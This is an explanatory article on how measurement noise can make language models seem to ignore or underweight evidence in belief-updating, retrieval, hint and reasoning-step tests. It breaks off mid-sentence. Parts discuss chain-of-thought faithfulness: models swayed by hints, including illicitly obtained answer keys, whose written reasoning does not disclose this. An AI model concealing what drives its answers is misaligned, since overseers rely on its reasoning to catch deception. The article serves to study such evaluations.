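# Errors-in-variables bias in claims that models ignore or underweight evidence

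## How tests of evidence use are built

Errors-in-variables bias is a distortion in statistical estimates that arises when a researcher wants to know how an outcome depends on a variable but can measure that variable only imperfectly. In the simplest case, random noise in the measurements makes the dependence look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation. Economists and psychologists have long had to allow for this bias.

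The same problem can arise in experiments on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. These models continue a text called the prompt. Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on information in the preceding text, such as a document, a hint, or the model's own reasoning. Many have concluded that the answer depends on this information weakly or not at all, usually because answers changed little when some measure of the information changed. The model may have disregarded the information, but the measure may also have been poor.

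People act on these conclusions. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and places the passages it finds in the prompt. A lawyer who reads the answer needs to know whether it rests on those passages or on what the model learned in training. Developers also need to decide whether retrieval is worth adding to a small model at all, a question that *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) addresses.

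Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety researchers hope that people who read it can catch flawed logic, bias or deception before harm occurs (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). That works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer, a condition that *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also sets for monitoring. A mistaken finding that models ignore their own reasoning could lead a developer to abandon a useful safeguard, and a mistaken finding that models use it would leave people relying on a useless one.

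### Slope, correlation and variance

Tests of evidence use compare the strength of the evidence, meaning how far it should move the answer, with how far the answer moved. Researchers often express evidence strength in log-odds. Odds restate a probability as a ratio, so 75 per cent becomes three to one. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so an even chance is zero. A clue that is three times as likely if A is true as if B is true should triple the odds of A over B, whatever they were before, which adds about 1.1 to the log-odds.

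Suppose three pieces of evidence should move a model's log-odds by 1, 2 and 3, but its answers move by 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The slope is the average change in the answer for each extra unit of evidence, here 0.5. The correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is a perfect 1, even though the answers move only half as far as they should. If a second model's answers move by 1.5, 1 and 3.5, its slope is 1, the ideal value, but its correlation is only 0.76 because the points scatter around the line.

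Variance measures how spread out a set of values is, and equals the average squared distance from the mean. When a researcher measures the strength of a hundred pieces of evidence, some of the variance comes from real differences between them and some from measurement error. The researcher can't tell from the measurements alone how much comes from each.

Measurement error matters because researchers rarely know the true strength of the evidence. They instead analyze a proxy for it, such as a rating, a label or an estimated effect. The slope, correlation or rate they calculate is the measured response.

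### Belief-updating tests

A belief-updating test is meant to show whether a model revises its beliefs by the right amount. A belief here is the probability the model gives to an answer. The model's prior is what it believed before it saw the evidence, including facts stored in training.

In an example from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), a model completes the sentence "My favourite author is" in a conversation about literature. The researchers measure the probabilities of Jane Austen and William Shakespeare before and after adding the remark "I prefer reading social observers." The observed update is the change in log-odds between the two writers. To calculate the expected update, the researchers name each writer first and measure how probable the model finds the remark. If the remark were three times as likely from an Austen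 reader as from a Shakespeare reader, a model that began at even odds should end at 75 per cent for Austen. If it ended at 60 per cent, its log-odds would have moved by 0.41 instead of the expected 1.10.

The researcher fits a regression line through pairs of expected and observed updates from many authors, remarks and topics. Perfect updating gives a slope of 1. A reader would infer from a slope near zero that the model ignores the evidence, and from a slope between zero and 1 that it updates too little. The expected update relies on a proxy. Imran and colleagues use the probability of an exact string of words as a "proxy for credence", or degree of belief, and that probability can depend on phrasing as well as meaning.

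Other tests use cruder proxies for the strength of evidence. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) grades new evidence about a patient as subtle, moderate or strong and tracks how much the model revises its risk assessment. Two findings can both be labeled "moderate" and still differ in what they should imply for the patient. A test can also measure the model's answer more carefully than it measures the evidence. For example, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) records each model's forecast before it sees any evidence and measures the change in log-odds from that forecast, so that a model gets no credit for what it already believed.

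### Context-use tests

In a context-use test, the evidence is a document, and the researcher compares answers given with and without it. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (Mahadi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on Bangladeshi law. For each question, one prompt contains five sections of one act, including the section that governs the question. The comparison prompt replaces that section with another from the same act, which removes the deciding rule but keeps the length and style of the material much the same.

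Researchers want to know whether a model drew on the governing section of a law, but they record whether it picked the right option. A model that learned the Penal Code in training could do well with or without the section, so a small drop in accuracy when the section is removed doesn't establish that the model was ignoring it, though that is the usual inference. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) therefore asks a model the same questions under four conditions: with no evidence, with the full text, with retrieved passages, and with only the passages that a human annotator marked as necessary. The no-evidence run estimates the prior, and the run with only the annotated passages shows how well the model can do when given the necessary evidence in isolation.

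Pandey has each model answer the questions without documents, and labels each question "known" or "unknown" for that model depending on whether its answer is right. These labels are also a proxy, since they use one answer to measure everything the model had stored on the subject. When a model fails to answer correctly even though the passage it was given contains the answer, Pandey also compares the wording of its response with the passage, and treats a lack of meaningful overlap as a sign that the model ignored the context.

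A wrong answer can have causes other than the model's failure to use evidence. Mahadi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: retrieval failures, where the search never found the relevant section; failures of the model to use that section; and scoring failures, where the software misread an answer because it came in an unexpected format.

### Hint tests

In a hint test, the researcher first asks the model a question without a hint. In Young's version, the researcher records the answer, say C, then asks again with an added line that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is B. Other hints use an answer the model supposedly gave earlier, an answer key hidden in formatting tags, or a key obtained through unauthorised access. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the model.

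Researchers calculate two rates from these tests. The influence rate is the share of hinted runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and a low rate suggests that the model ignores hints. The acknowledgement rate is the share of influenced answers whose chain of thought mentions the hint's role. Researchers infer from a low acknowledgement rate that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

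Both rates are proxies for something harder to observe. Researchers treat a single switch in the answer between two runs as a sign that the hint caused the answer. They then use a keyword search or another language model to judge whether the reasoning discloses that cause. Errors in either label affect the final percentage.

### Step tests

Step tests similarly check whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote beforehand. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several versions. One cuts the reasoning short and has the model answer from what remains. Another inserts a mistake into the reasoning and lets the model continue from there. In the paper's example, an algebra problem states that 30 per cent of a fictional people own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the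 two and chose 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 in its reasoning to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 per cent.

Lanham and colleagues reason that if a mistake planted in a model's reasoning changes its answer, the model is "likely not ignoring" that reasoning. An unchanged answer doesn't establish that the altered step did nothing, because the model may have noticed the error or reached the same result by another route. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes many such null effects to redundancy in reasoning chains, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, point out that a deleted idea can reappear a few sentences later.

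Whether a changed answer counts for or against the model also depends on the edit. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) summarises the conventions. An unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness after truncation or a planted mistake, but after a paraphrase a changed answer counts against the model, because the meaning stayed the same.

Newer versions replace the yes-or-no record with a probability. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, have the model finish its answer many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. They measure the step's importance as the change in how often the model reaches its original answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compare completions that contain a given sentence with completions in which the model wrote something with a different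 meaning in its place. In both cases the proxy is an estimated effect, and a step or sentence with an estimate near zero is easily described as "ignored".

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Each of those completions is a rollout, which is one sampled run of the model from a given starting text. Rollouts differ because a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A one-word difference early in a long chain of thought can change the reasoning that follows, which is why Macar and colleagues argue that a single sample gives too little information about what caused a decision.

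Setting the "temperature" of sampling to zero makes the software take the most probable piece every time, which in principle removes the randomness. But commercial services still return different results at that setting, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the same for repeated evaluations of AI agents.

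The variation can be large enough to look like an effect. If a model answers B on 70 per cent of runs and A on the rest, two runs on an identical prompt will disagree 42 per cent of the time. Averaging over more runs reduces the error. With 50 rollouts, the estimate of that 70 per cent will typically be off by six or seven percentage points, and with 100 by four or five. Du and colleagues use 50 at each step and Bogdan and colleagues use 100. A few repeats may be enough for ordinary benchmark scores, which already average over many questions. *Jais 3* (2026) runs its own models three times on each benchmark.

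### Ignoring, underweighting and not mentioning

Accounts of these tests tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The strongest is that a model ignores the information. Taken literally, this means its answer would be the same whatever the information was, so any real response, however small, refutes it. A measured response close to zero supports the claim only if the proxy was good enough to detect a real response.

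A claim that a model underweights evidence requires a standard for how much the evidence should change the model's prediction. Coin tosses provide one. An observer who starts with no view of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should put the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 50 per cent. After one more head, an observer who had seen two tosses should move to 60 per cent, and one who had seen forty should move to only about 51 per cent. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish a belief's content, which is what it currently predicts, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. A model whose prediction hardly changes may therefore be neglecting the new evidence or giving appropriate weight to the evidence it already had.

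To tell these apart, Li and colleagues show a model an old record of tosses and then a set of new ones, and regress its answer on the share of heads in each. For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, the slope on the old tosses should be four times the slope on the new ones. The researcher also knows the evidence exactly in this design, which is rarely true of a legal section or a patient's chart.

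A model can make full use of evidence without mentioning it. In a hint test, the acknowledgement rate covers only answers that the researcher has already classed as moved by the hint, so a model that doesn't mention the hint in one of those answers cannot have ignored it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such an omission may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation leaves things out. A model can also mention evidence without basing its answer on it. Its chain of thought may bring up the professor's opinion in a closing check after the model has settled on its answer by other means, or it may cite a passage that, as Xia notes, it never turned into the answer.

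## How noise in a proxy shrinks a measured response

Because of attenuation, a model can weigh every piece of evidence correctly and still show a measured slope well below 1. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, traces the problem to the 1870s and calls the result the "Iron Law of Econometrics" because estimates are usually smaller than expected.

### The attenuation formula

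Let X be the true strength of a piece of evidence in log-odds, and let Y be how far the model's log-odds move when it sees that evidence. Measure both from their averages, so that no constant is needed, and suppose that

Y = bX + e

Here b is the weight the model gives to evidence. It is 1 if the model updates by the right amount and 0 if it ignores the evidence. The term e covers everything else that moves the answer, such as prompt wording or sampling randomness, and is unrelated to X.

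The researcher sees a proxy instead of X:

W = X + U

U is the measurement error. Statisticians call the error classical if it averages zero and is unrelated to both X and e. For example, a rater makes classical errors if they score some findings too high and others too low for no systematic reason.

Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, gives a slope equal to the covariance of W and Y divided by the variance of W. Covariance measures how much two quantities move together. It is the mean, across items, of one quantity's deviation from its average multiplied by the other's deviation from its average. Unrelated quantities have a covariance of zero, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance.

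Since W is X + U and Y is bX + e, their covariance has four parts: b × var(X), b × cov(U, X), cov(X, e) and cov(U, e). The last three are zero under the assumptions above, so only b × var(X) remains, and the noise has dropped out. It doesn't drop out of the variance of W, which is var(X) + var(U), because the variances of unrelated quantities add. As the number of items grows, the fitted slope therefore tends to

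b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(U))

The fraction that multiplies b is the proxy's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true differences. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019) give the same formula for medical measurements such as blood pressure. They estimate the reliability by measuring some people twice.

Noise in a proxy affects which items get extreme readings. When a researcher rates a large set of findings for strength, the highest-rated are partly the strongest findings and partly those the researcher happened to overrate. Their true strength is, on average, less extreme than their ratings, so a model that responds to true strength will move less than expected from the ratings. The same happens in reverse among the lowest-rated findings, so the line relating the model's response to the ratings is flatter than the line relating it to true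 strength.

### A worked example

A model that weights evidence correctly has b = 1. If the true strength of the evidence has a variance of 3 and the proxy's noise has a variance of 2, the proxy's reliability is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6, and the model's fitted slope tends to 0.6. A researcher who ignored the noise would wrongly report that the model underweights evidence by 40 per cent.

If the true strengths and the errors both follow a bell curve, evidence that the proxy places 5 units above the mean might, on average, really be only 3 units above it. The model correctly moves by 3, but the researcher expects it to move by 5.

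The measured slope shrinks more as the noise grows relative to the real spread of the evidence. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), which examines the same bias in models trained on noisy inputs, gives two reference points. The slope shrinks by about 10 per cent if the typical error is a third of the typical true difference, and by half if the two are equal.

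Physiologists face a similar problem. Some argue that the body compensates for exercise by saving energy elsewhere, and they cite slopes below 1 between measures of energy use as evidence. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive or Constrained?* points out that errors in measuring activity could bring the fitted slope below 1 even if the true slope were 1. It remains unclear how much of the published effect comes from these errors.

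Collecting more items doesn't remove the bias. Suppose e, the other influences on the model's answer, has a variance of 1. With 100 pieces of evidence, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope in the worked example would run from about 0.47 to 0.73. With 10,000, it would run from about 0.59 to 0.61. The larger study would look far more convincing, but its interval would still be centred near 0.6 instead of the true slope.

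*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) shows in simulations that noise in a proxy shrinks the estimated slope, and that a larger sample does not correct this. The simulations follow a common practice in political science, where a researcher uses a language model to score documents and then enters the scores in a regression. The true slope was −2. At the lowest of three noise levels, the typical error of the ordinary estimate was 0.177 with 5,000 documents, 0.168 with 20,000 and 0.173 with 50,000. At the highest noise level, the estimates fell most of the way to zero at every sample size.

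Classical error is a bigger problem for claims that a model underweights evidence than for claims that it ignores evidence. The error multiplies the slope by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't reduce a real response to zero or reverse its sign. If the reliability is 0.6 and the measured slope is 0.05, the corrected slope is only about 0.08.

Noise can make a weak response harder to detect. For a model with b = 0.3 and a test with only 20 items, a perfect measure of the evidence would typically give a slope 2.3 standard errors from zero, just past the usual significance threshold of about 2.1. The noisy proxy would typically give a slope only 1.7 standard errors from zero. The researcher might then report no significant effect, which readers can easily take to mean that the model ignored the evidence.

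### Noise in the answer

Random error in the answer, unlike random error in the proxy, doesn't shrink the slope. Suppose the researcher records Y + V, where V is noise unrelated to everything else, perhaps because each answer comes from a single rollout. The covariance with W doesn't change, since V is unrelated to W, and the variance of W doesn't depend on the answer, so the slope is the same as before. As Hausman explains, the noise only makes the estimate less precise and the fit looser.

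A correlation does shrink, because it is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both variables, and V increases the standard deviation of the answers. The table continues the worked example with 100 items. In the rows with noisy answers, V has a variance of 4.

| What the researcher measures with error | Slope | 95 per cent interval for the slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.89 to 1.11 | 0.87 |
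| The answer | 1.0 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.61 |
| The evidence | 0.6 | 0.47 to 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.38 to 0.82 | 0.47 |

The model is the same in every row, and it weights the evidence correctly. At least half of the drop in the correlation between evidence and answers, from 0.87 to 0.47, comes from noise in the answers, which doesn't affect the slope. Many readers would still take a correlation of 0.47 as a sign of weak evidence use.

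Researchers often convert proxy ratings to standard scores, which have a variance of 1 whatever the original scale. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, show that noise then multiplies the slope by the square root of the reliability instead of the reliability itself. In the worked example, the answer moves by 1.73 for each standard deviation of the true evidence, but the fitted slope is 1.34 for each standard deviation of the proxy, a loss of 23 per cent rather than 40. A researcher who divided 1.34 by 0.6 would get 2.24 and wrongly conclude that the model overreacts to evidence.

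The rule that noise in the answer is harmless does not hold for yes/no answers. An error can only turn a "yes" into a "no" or a "no" into a "yes", so it depends on the true answer and narrows the gap between the groups. Hausman reports simulations in which mislabelling as few as 2 per cent of outcomes caused significant bias in the models that statisticians usually fit to yes/no data. In a simulated drug trial with a true effect of 1.0, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) obtained an estimate of about 0.62 when an annotator mislabelled outcomes at random.

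The formula for a noisy proxy is also only approximate when the answer is yes or no. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that the bias has no exact formula in logistic regression, the most common method for such data. Multiplying the true effect by the reliability comes close to the measured effect if the true effect is small to moderate or the noise is small.

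Changes in probability can misrepresent how much a model responded, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Evidence that should add 2.4 to the log-odds moves a model 42 points, from 50 per cent to about 92 per cent, but moves a model that began at 90 per cent only 9 points, to 99 per cent. If the researcher records percentage points, the second model seems to have responded much less, although both gave the evidence its full weight.

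Log-odds avoid this problem but create another at the extremes. A model that gives an answer with 98 per cent probability has about a 36 per cent chance of giving it in all of 50 rollouts. The estimated probability is then 100 per cent, which has infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to cap the estimate. If the cap is 99 per cent, the largest log-odds in the data will be 4.6. A model that started at even odds and correctly moved by 6 in log-odds would appear to have moved by only 4.6, a shortfall of 23 per cent caused entirely by the cap.

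### Berkson error

Some errors in a proxy don't flatten the slope. In 1950 the statistician Joseph Berkson described one kind, in which the true value scatters around the recorded one rather than the other way around. *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2018) gives Berkson's example of a laboratory worker who pipettes a set volume into test tubes. The worker records the same volume for every tube, but the actual volumes vary slightly around it. Berkson error also arises when researchers assign a group's average to every member, as *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* describes for studies of environmental exposures such as radiation.

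Let X = W + U, with U unrelated to W. The covariance of W and Y is then b × var(W), and dividing by var(W) gives a slope of exactly b. Suppose a researcher sorts six findings into three grades and records each finding's strength as its grade's average. The two subtle findings have true strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, the two moderate ones 1.5 and 2.5, and the two strong ones 2.5 and 3.5, so the recorded strengths are 1, 2 and 3. A model that weights evidence correctly will move by 1, 2 and 3 on average across the grades, so the fitted slope is still 1 and only the correlation falls, to 0.85.

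This protection requires each recorded value to be the true average for its group, which graded tests of clinical reasoning, for example, rarely establish. If the true average strengths were 1, 1.5 and 2 but the researcher coded them as 1, 2 and 3, a perfect model would have a slope of 0.5. If raters also often put findings in the wrong grade, the grades' true averages move closer together and the slope shrinks further.

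Unlike Berkson error in the evidence, Berkson error in the answer flattens the slope. It can arise when a researcher replaces the answer with a prediction of it, such as a classifier's estimate of a model's confidence based on its wording. Good predictions vary less than the values they predict, so the measured response shrinks. Freedman gives an example from a study of diet and education, in which an equation predicted people's potassium intake from questionnaires. Predicted intake was 66 milligrams per 1,000 kilocalories higher for people with postgraduate education than for people with a high school education, while an unbiased estimate put the difference at 220.

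### Evidence set by the experimenter

A researcher can avoid noise in the proxy by setting the strength of the evidence directly. Suppose a prompt describes a machine that inspects parts and gives the right verdict 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the part is faulty. A verdict of "faulty" is three times as likely for a faulty part as for a sound one, so it should add 1.1 to the log-odds that the part is faulty. Here var(U) is zero, so the reliability in the worked example would be 3/(3 + 0) = 1. If the model's log-odds moved by only 0.66, measurement error in the evidence could not explain the shortfall. The coin-toss test that Li and colleagues use has the same advantage.

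The researcher still needs to be sure that the model should take the stated figure at face value, since a model may have good reason to discount a claim in a prompt and respond less to it. A researcher who asks a second language model to write evidence of a chosen strength has less control, because the text may turn out stronger or weaker than intended. If the texts hit their targets on average, this is Berkson error and does not bias the slope. If the second model writes weak evidence whatever the target, the slope will be too low.

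### Errors shared by the proxy and the answer

The derivation assumed that the proxy's noise was unrelated to the other influences on the answer. Without that assumption, cov(U, e) stays in the numerator and the slope tends to

(b × var(X) + cov(U, e)) / (var(X) + var(U))

With the numbers from the worked example, a shared error with a covariance of 1 raises the slope from 0.6 to 0.8. A covariance of 2 raises it to 1, which is correct only because the two errors happen to cancel. A covariance of 3 raises it to 1.2, and the model seems to overreact. The slope is most misleading when the model ignores the evidence completely (b = 0). A covariance of 2 then gives a slope of 0.4, which looks like moderate use of the evidence.

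When one language model rates both a document and how strongly the answer agrees with it, the two ratings can easily share errors. For example, a judge that favours confident prose may overrate both when the document is confidently written. Canen and Enamorado allow for such errors and note that the bias may then differ from ordinary attenuation. In some of their simulations, the uncorrected slope was well above the true one.

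Errors in the measured answer can also correlate with the evidence, even when the evidence is known exactly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through this case for studies that replace human participants with language models. The estimated slope shifts by the covariance of the predictor and the error, divided by the variance of the predictor. Suppose a judge scores answers 0.1 too high when a document is present and 0.1 too low when it is absent. The errors average zero over the whole test, but a model that ignored the document would seem to gain 0.2 from it.

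Errors concentrated in the treated group can bias an estimate more than a larger number of random errors. In the simulated drug trial from *Benchmark Illusion*, one annotator made random mistakes. A second was more accurate overall but missed side effects specifically among patients who took the drug. The true effect was 1.0, and the estimate was 0.62 with the first annotator's labels and 0.37 with the second's.

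### Errors that depend on the true value

A rater's mistakes may also vary with the strength of the evidence. A constant error is the mildest kind of mistake. If a rater scores everything one point too high, all the data on the graph shift sideways by the same amount and the slope stays the same, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates with simulated data.

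Raters who avoid the ends of the scale have a larger effect. Suppose a rater records half the true strength, so evidence worth 4 gets a 2 and evidence worth 2 gets a 1. A model that weights evidence correctly moves by 4 and 2, so its fitted slope is 2. A rater who records twice the true strength would give the same model a slope of 0.5.

Compression and random noise can also offset each other. In the worked example, halving the true strengths reduces their variance from 3 to 0.75. If the rater also adds random noise with a variance of 0.75, the fitted slope is exactly 1, so a slope of 1 doesn't prove that the proxy is good. Hausman notes that when errors are related to the true values, slopes are not always too low, although they often still are.

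Standard methods can correct for small errors in annotations by language models if those errors are roughly classical, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). If the errors are large and correlated with other variables, the estimate stays biased however much data is collected, and a correction designed for classical error can make the bias worse. In a test with several predictors, such as evidence strength and prior knowledge, noise in one can also bias the estimate for another upward or downward.

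### How large the noise tends to be

*Measuring Measurement Error* (Pancost and Schaller, 2021) provides the broadest estimate of typical noise. It draws on 2,552 regressions from 323 papers in leading economics and finance journals. For each regression, the original paper reported both an ordinary slope and one estimated with an instrumental variable, which is a second variable that tracks the true quantity but is unrelated to the proxy's noise. If the instrument is valid, noise in the proxy doesn't shrink the instrumental-variable slope.

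Noise in a proxy removes a fixed share of the slope, so the gap between the ordinary and instrumented estimates should grow with the true effect. Pancost and Schaller illustrate this with two papers. In the first, which relates house prices to retail prices, the ordinary estimate is 6.80 per cent and the instrumented estimate is 15.3 per cent, a gap of 8.5. In the second, which relates competition to productivity, the estimates are 3.50 and 4.68 per cent, a gap of 1.18. From the second paper to the first, the gap grows by 7.32 and the instrumented estimate by 10.62. The ratio of these increases implies that 69 per cent of the variance in these proxies is noise.

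The method gives 39.0 per cent for the full sample, close to the 40 per cent in the worked example. It gives 33.6 per cent when only the main regression from each paper is used, and 66.6 per cent for the 1,015 regressions that Pancost and Schaller could convert to common units. In summary, they say that noise makes up over 30 per cent of the variation in the average regressor (the variable on the right-hand side of the equation).

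These estimates assume that the instruments are valid and that the size of an effect is unrelated to how noisy its proxy is. Selective publication of striking results doesn't seem to explain them, since treating every statistically insignificant instrumented estimate as zero gives 39.3 per cent. The sample may still overstate the problem, because economists tend to look for an instrument when they already distrust the ordinary estimate, though only 27 per cent of the papers mention measurement error as a reason for using one.

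Much of this noise would remain even if the proxy were recorded perfectly. Pancost and Schaller give the example of using years in prison as a proxy for exposure to criminality. Even with perfect records, two people with the same sentence could have had very different exposure. Tests of language models have the same problem, for instance when Pandey uses a single answer to label what a model already knows.

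Changes are often noisier than levels. Pancost and Schaller cite earlier research that compared people's reported earnings with official records. Noise made up 8 to 18 per cent of the variance in earnings but 19 to 35 per cent of the variance in changes in earnings. Subtracting one measurement from another removes the true variation they share and keeps the errors of both. Suppose a researcher uses the proxy from the worked example twice, and the two true values have a correlation of 0.5. The true change has a variance of 3 and the noise in the change has a variance of 4, so the reliability falls from 0.6 to 0.43. Step tests can have this problem when they measure a step's importance as the difference between two estimated rates.

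In medical data, reliability varies widely with the type of measure. *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables* (Rutter, Millard and colleagues, 2023) compared repeated measurements of volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The median reliability was 0.85 for medical imaging, 0.64 for measures from the first visit and 0.35 for what people remembered eating over the previous day. Months or years passed between the repeats, so some of the apparent noise was real change.

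There is less evidence on language models as measuring instruments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two older OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times each. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. A researcher who used one GPT-4o-mini score as a proxy for evidence strength could expect about as much shrinkage as in the worked example. In Canen and Enamorado's reanalysis of speeches in the German parliament, correcting for noise in a machine-generated measure raised most of the estimated effects by 50 to 100 per cent. If that noise was classical, the measure's reliability was between 0.50 and 0.67.

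None of these figures transfers directly to a new test, because reliability depends on the items as well as the instrument. Yagubyan used only 29 tasks and deliberately chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, which leaves little true variation for a judge to detect. If the noise variance is 2, reliability is 0.9 for a set of evidence with a true variance of 18, but 0.33 for a set with a true variance of 1. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a reliability statistic can appear to describe the judge when it describes the set of responses.

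Repeated scoring also misses any error that recurs. Morgan and colleagues' blood pressure figures imply a reliability of 0.65 for a single systolic reading and 0.67 for the average of two readings from the same visit. If the errors in the two readings had been independent, averaging the readings would have raised the reliability to nearly 0.8. A language model that overrates any document containing precise numbers will do so on every run. A researcher who checks only whether its scores repeat will count that error as a true difference in the evidence.

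## Tests of belief updating

Psychologists compared people's belief updates with Bayes' theorem decades before anyone tested a language model this way, and they argued for years over how much of what they found was random error. Under the theorem, a person should multiply their odds by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

### Conservatism in people

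In the early 1960s, Ward Edwards and colleagues at the University of Michigan had students watch an experimenter draw poker chips from a bag and judge whether the bag was mostly red or mostly blue. The students knew the proportions in each type of bag. If each bag holds 70 chips of one colour and 30 of the other, a red chip multiplies the odds of a mostly red bag by 70/30, or 2.33, and a blue chip divides them by the same amount. After 12 red chips and 8 blue ones, a student who began at even odds should put the odds of a mostly red bag at about 30 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent.

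The students revised their probabilities in the right direction, but by far too little. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, reports the slope of each student's log-odds against the correct log-odds. Five students reported probabilities by dividing 100 washers between two pegs, and their slopes ranged from 0.15 to 0.31. With a slope of 0.23, a student would be only 69 per cent sure after those 20 chips. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, called this conservatism and found it in three experiments. It did not depend on the prior probabilities or fade as chips accumulated, but it was weaker when each chip was less informative.

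Attenuation can't explain these slopes, because the experimenter knew the strength of the evidence exactly, and random noise in the answers doesn't flatten a line fitted to log-odds. Students who gave odds instead of percentages still had average slopes of only 0.31 and 0.35, so any reluctance to go near the ends of the percentage scale doesn't fully explain the low slopes either. Edwards notes that the students behaved as if they disbelieved the experimenter's description of the bags and thought the true split was closer to 55–45.

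Edwards also mentions an unpublished study by H. C. A. Dale, in which people supplied their own estimates of how probable the data were under each hypothesis and were still conservative. Attenuation could have contributed to that conservatism, because such estimates are a noisy proxy for the strength of the evidence. Many tests of language models resemble Dale's study more than the poker-chip experiments.

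### Underconfident and overconfident at once

Studies of calibration, which compare people's stated confidence with how often they are right, found the opposite of conservatism: people were generally too sure of themselves. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. Researchers who found conservatism had analysed subjective probability as a function of objective probability, and researchers who found overconfidence had done the reverse. Erev and colleagues then reproduced both effects with a model in which random error disturbs a person's true judgments.

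Suppose a person faces equal numbers of events with true probabilities of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 per cent. The odds are 1:9, 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1, so each step triples the odds. The person judges every event correctly but reports a probability one step too high half the time and one step too low the other half. For an event with a true probability of 75 per cent, the person therefore reports 50 or 90 per cent.

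| Probability (per cent) | Average report for events with this true probability | Average true probability of events with this report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 25 |
| 25 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 86 | 75 |

The person is neither underconfident nor overconfident. The middle column still looks like underconfidence, because the average reports are closer to 50 than the truth is, and the last column looks like overconfidence, because events the person called 90 per cent likely happen only 75 per cent of the time.

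In log-odds, random errors cancel on average, so regressing reports on true values gives a slope of 1. Regressing true values on reports gives a slope of 0.67, so only the apparent overconfidence remains. Random error could therefore produce apparent conservatism in studies that average probabilities, but not the low log-odds slopes that Edwards reports.

Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, objected that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to use the term for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain. The original finding, that people are too confident that their answers are correct, concerns averages rather than the slope of a line. In the example, the reports and the true probabilities both average 50 per cent, which supports Harvey's distinction. But random error can also create a gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the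 same person must pick the more likely outcome each time and say how sure they are, their confidence averages 77 per cent, but they are right only 71 per cent of the time.

Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method to estimate how much overconfidence random error would produce and to test whether people show more. It compares people's judgments with those of a perfectly calibrated judge whose answers contain random error. In their new study, people were clearly more overconfident than random error alone would explain.

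Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) continued the argument in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. Their review of studies that used general knowledge questions found very little support for a real bias, and an error model closely fitted almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory. Later that year, the same journal published *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a critique of Erev and colleagues.

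Juslin and colleagues separate two sources of scatter in the relationship between people's confidence and their accuracy. Some of it comes from measurement error and would disappear if confidence were measured better. The rest would remain, because even a person's true confidence is only loosely related to their accuracy. A language model could likewise overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence in no particular pattern. That would be a real flaw in the model, but in a regression it looks the same as noise in the measured answers.

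### Belief updates from token probabilities

Imran and colleagues take both the expected and the observed update from the model itself, as Dale did with people. For two possible answers c₁ and c₂, such as Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and a piece of evidence x, the two quantities are

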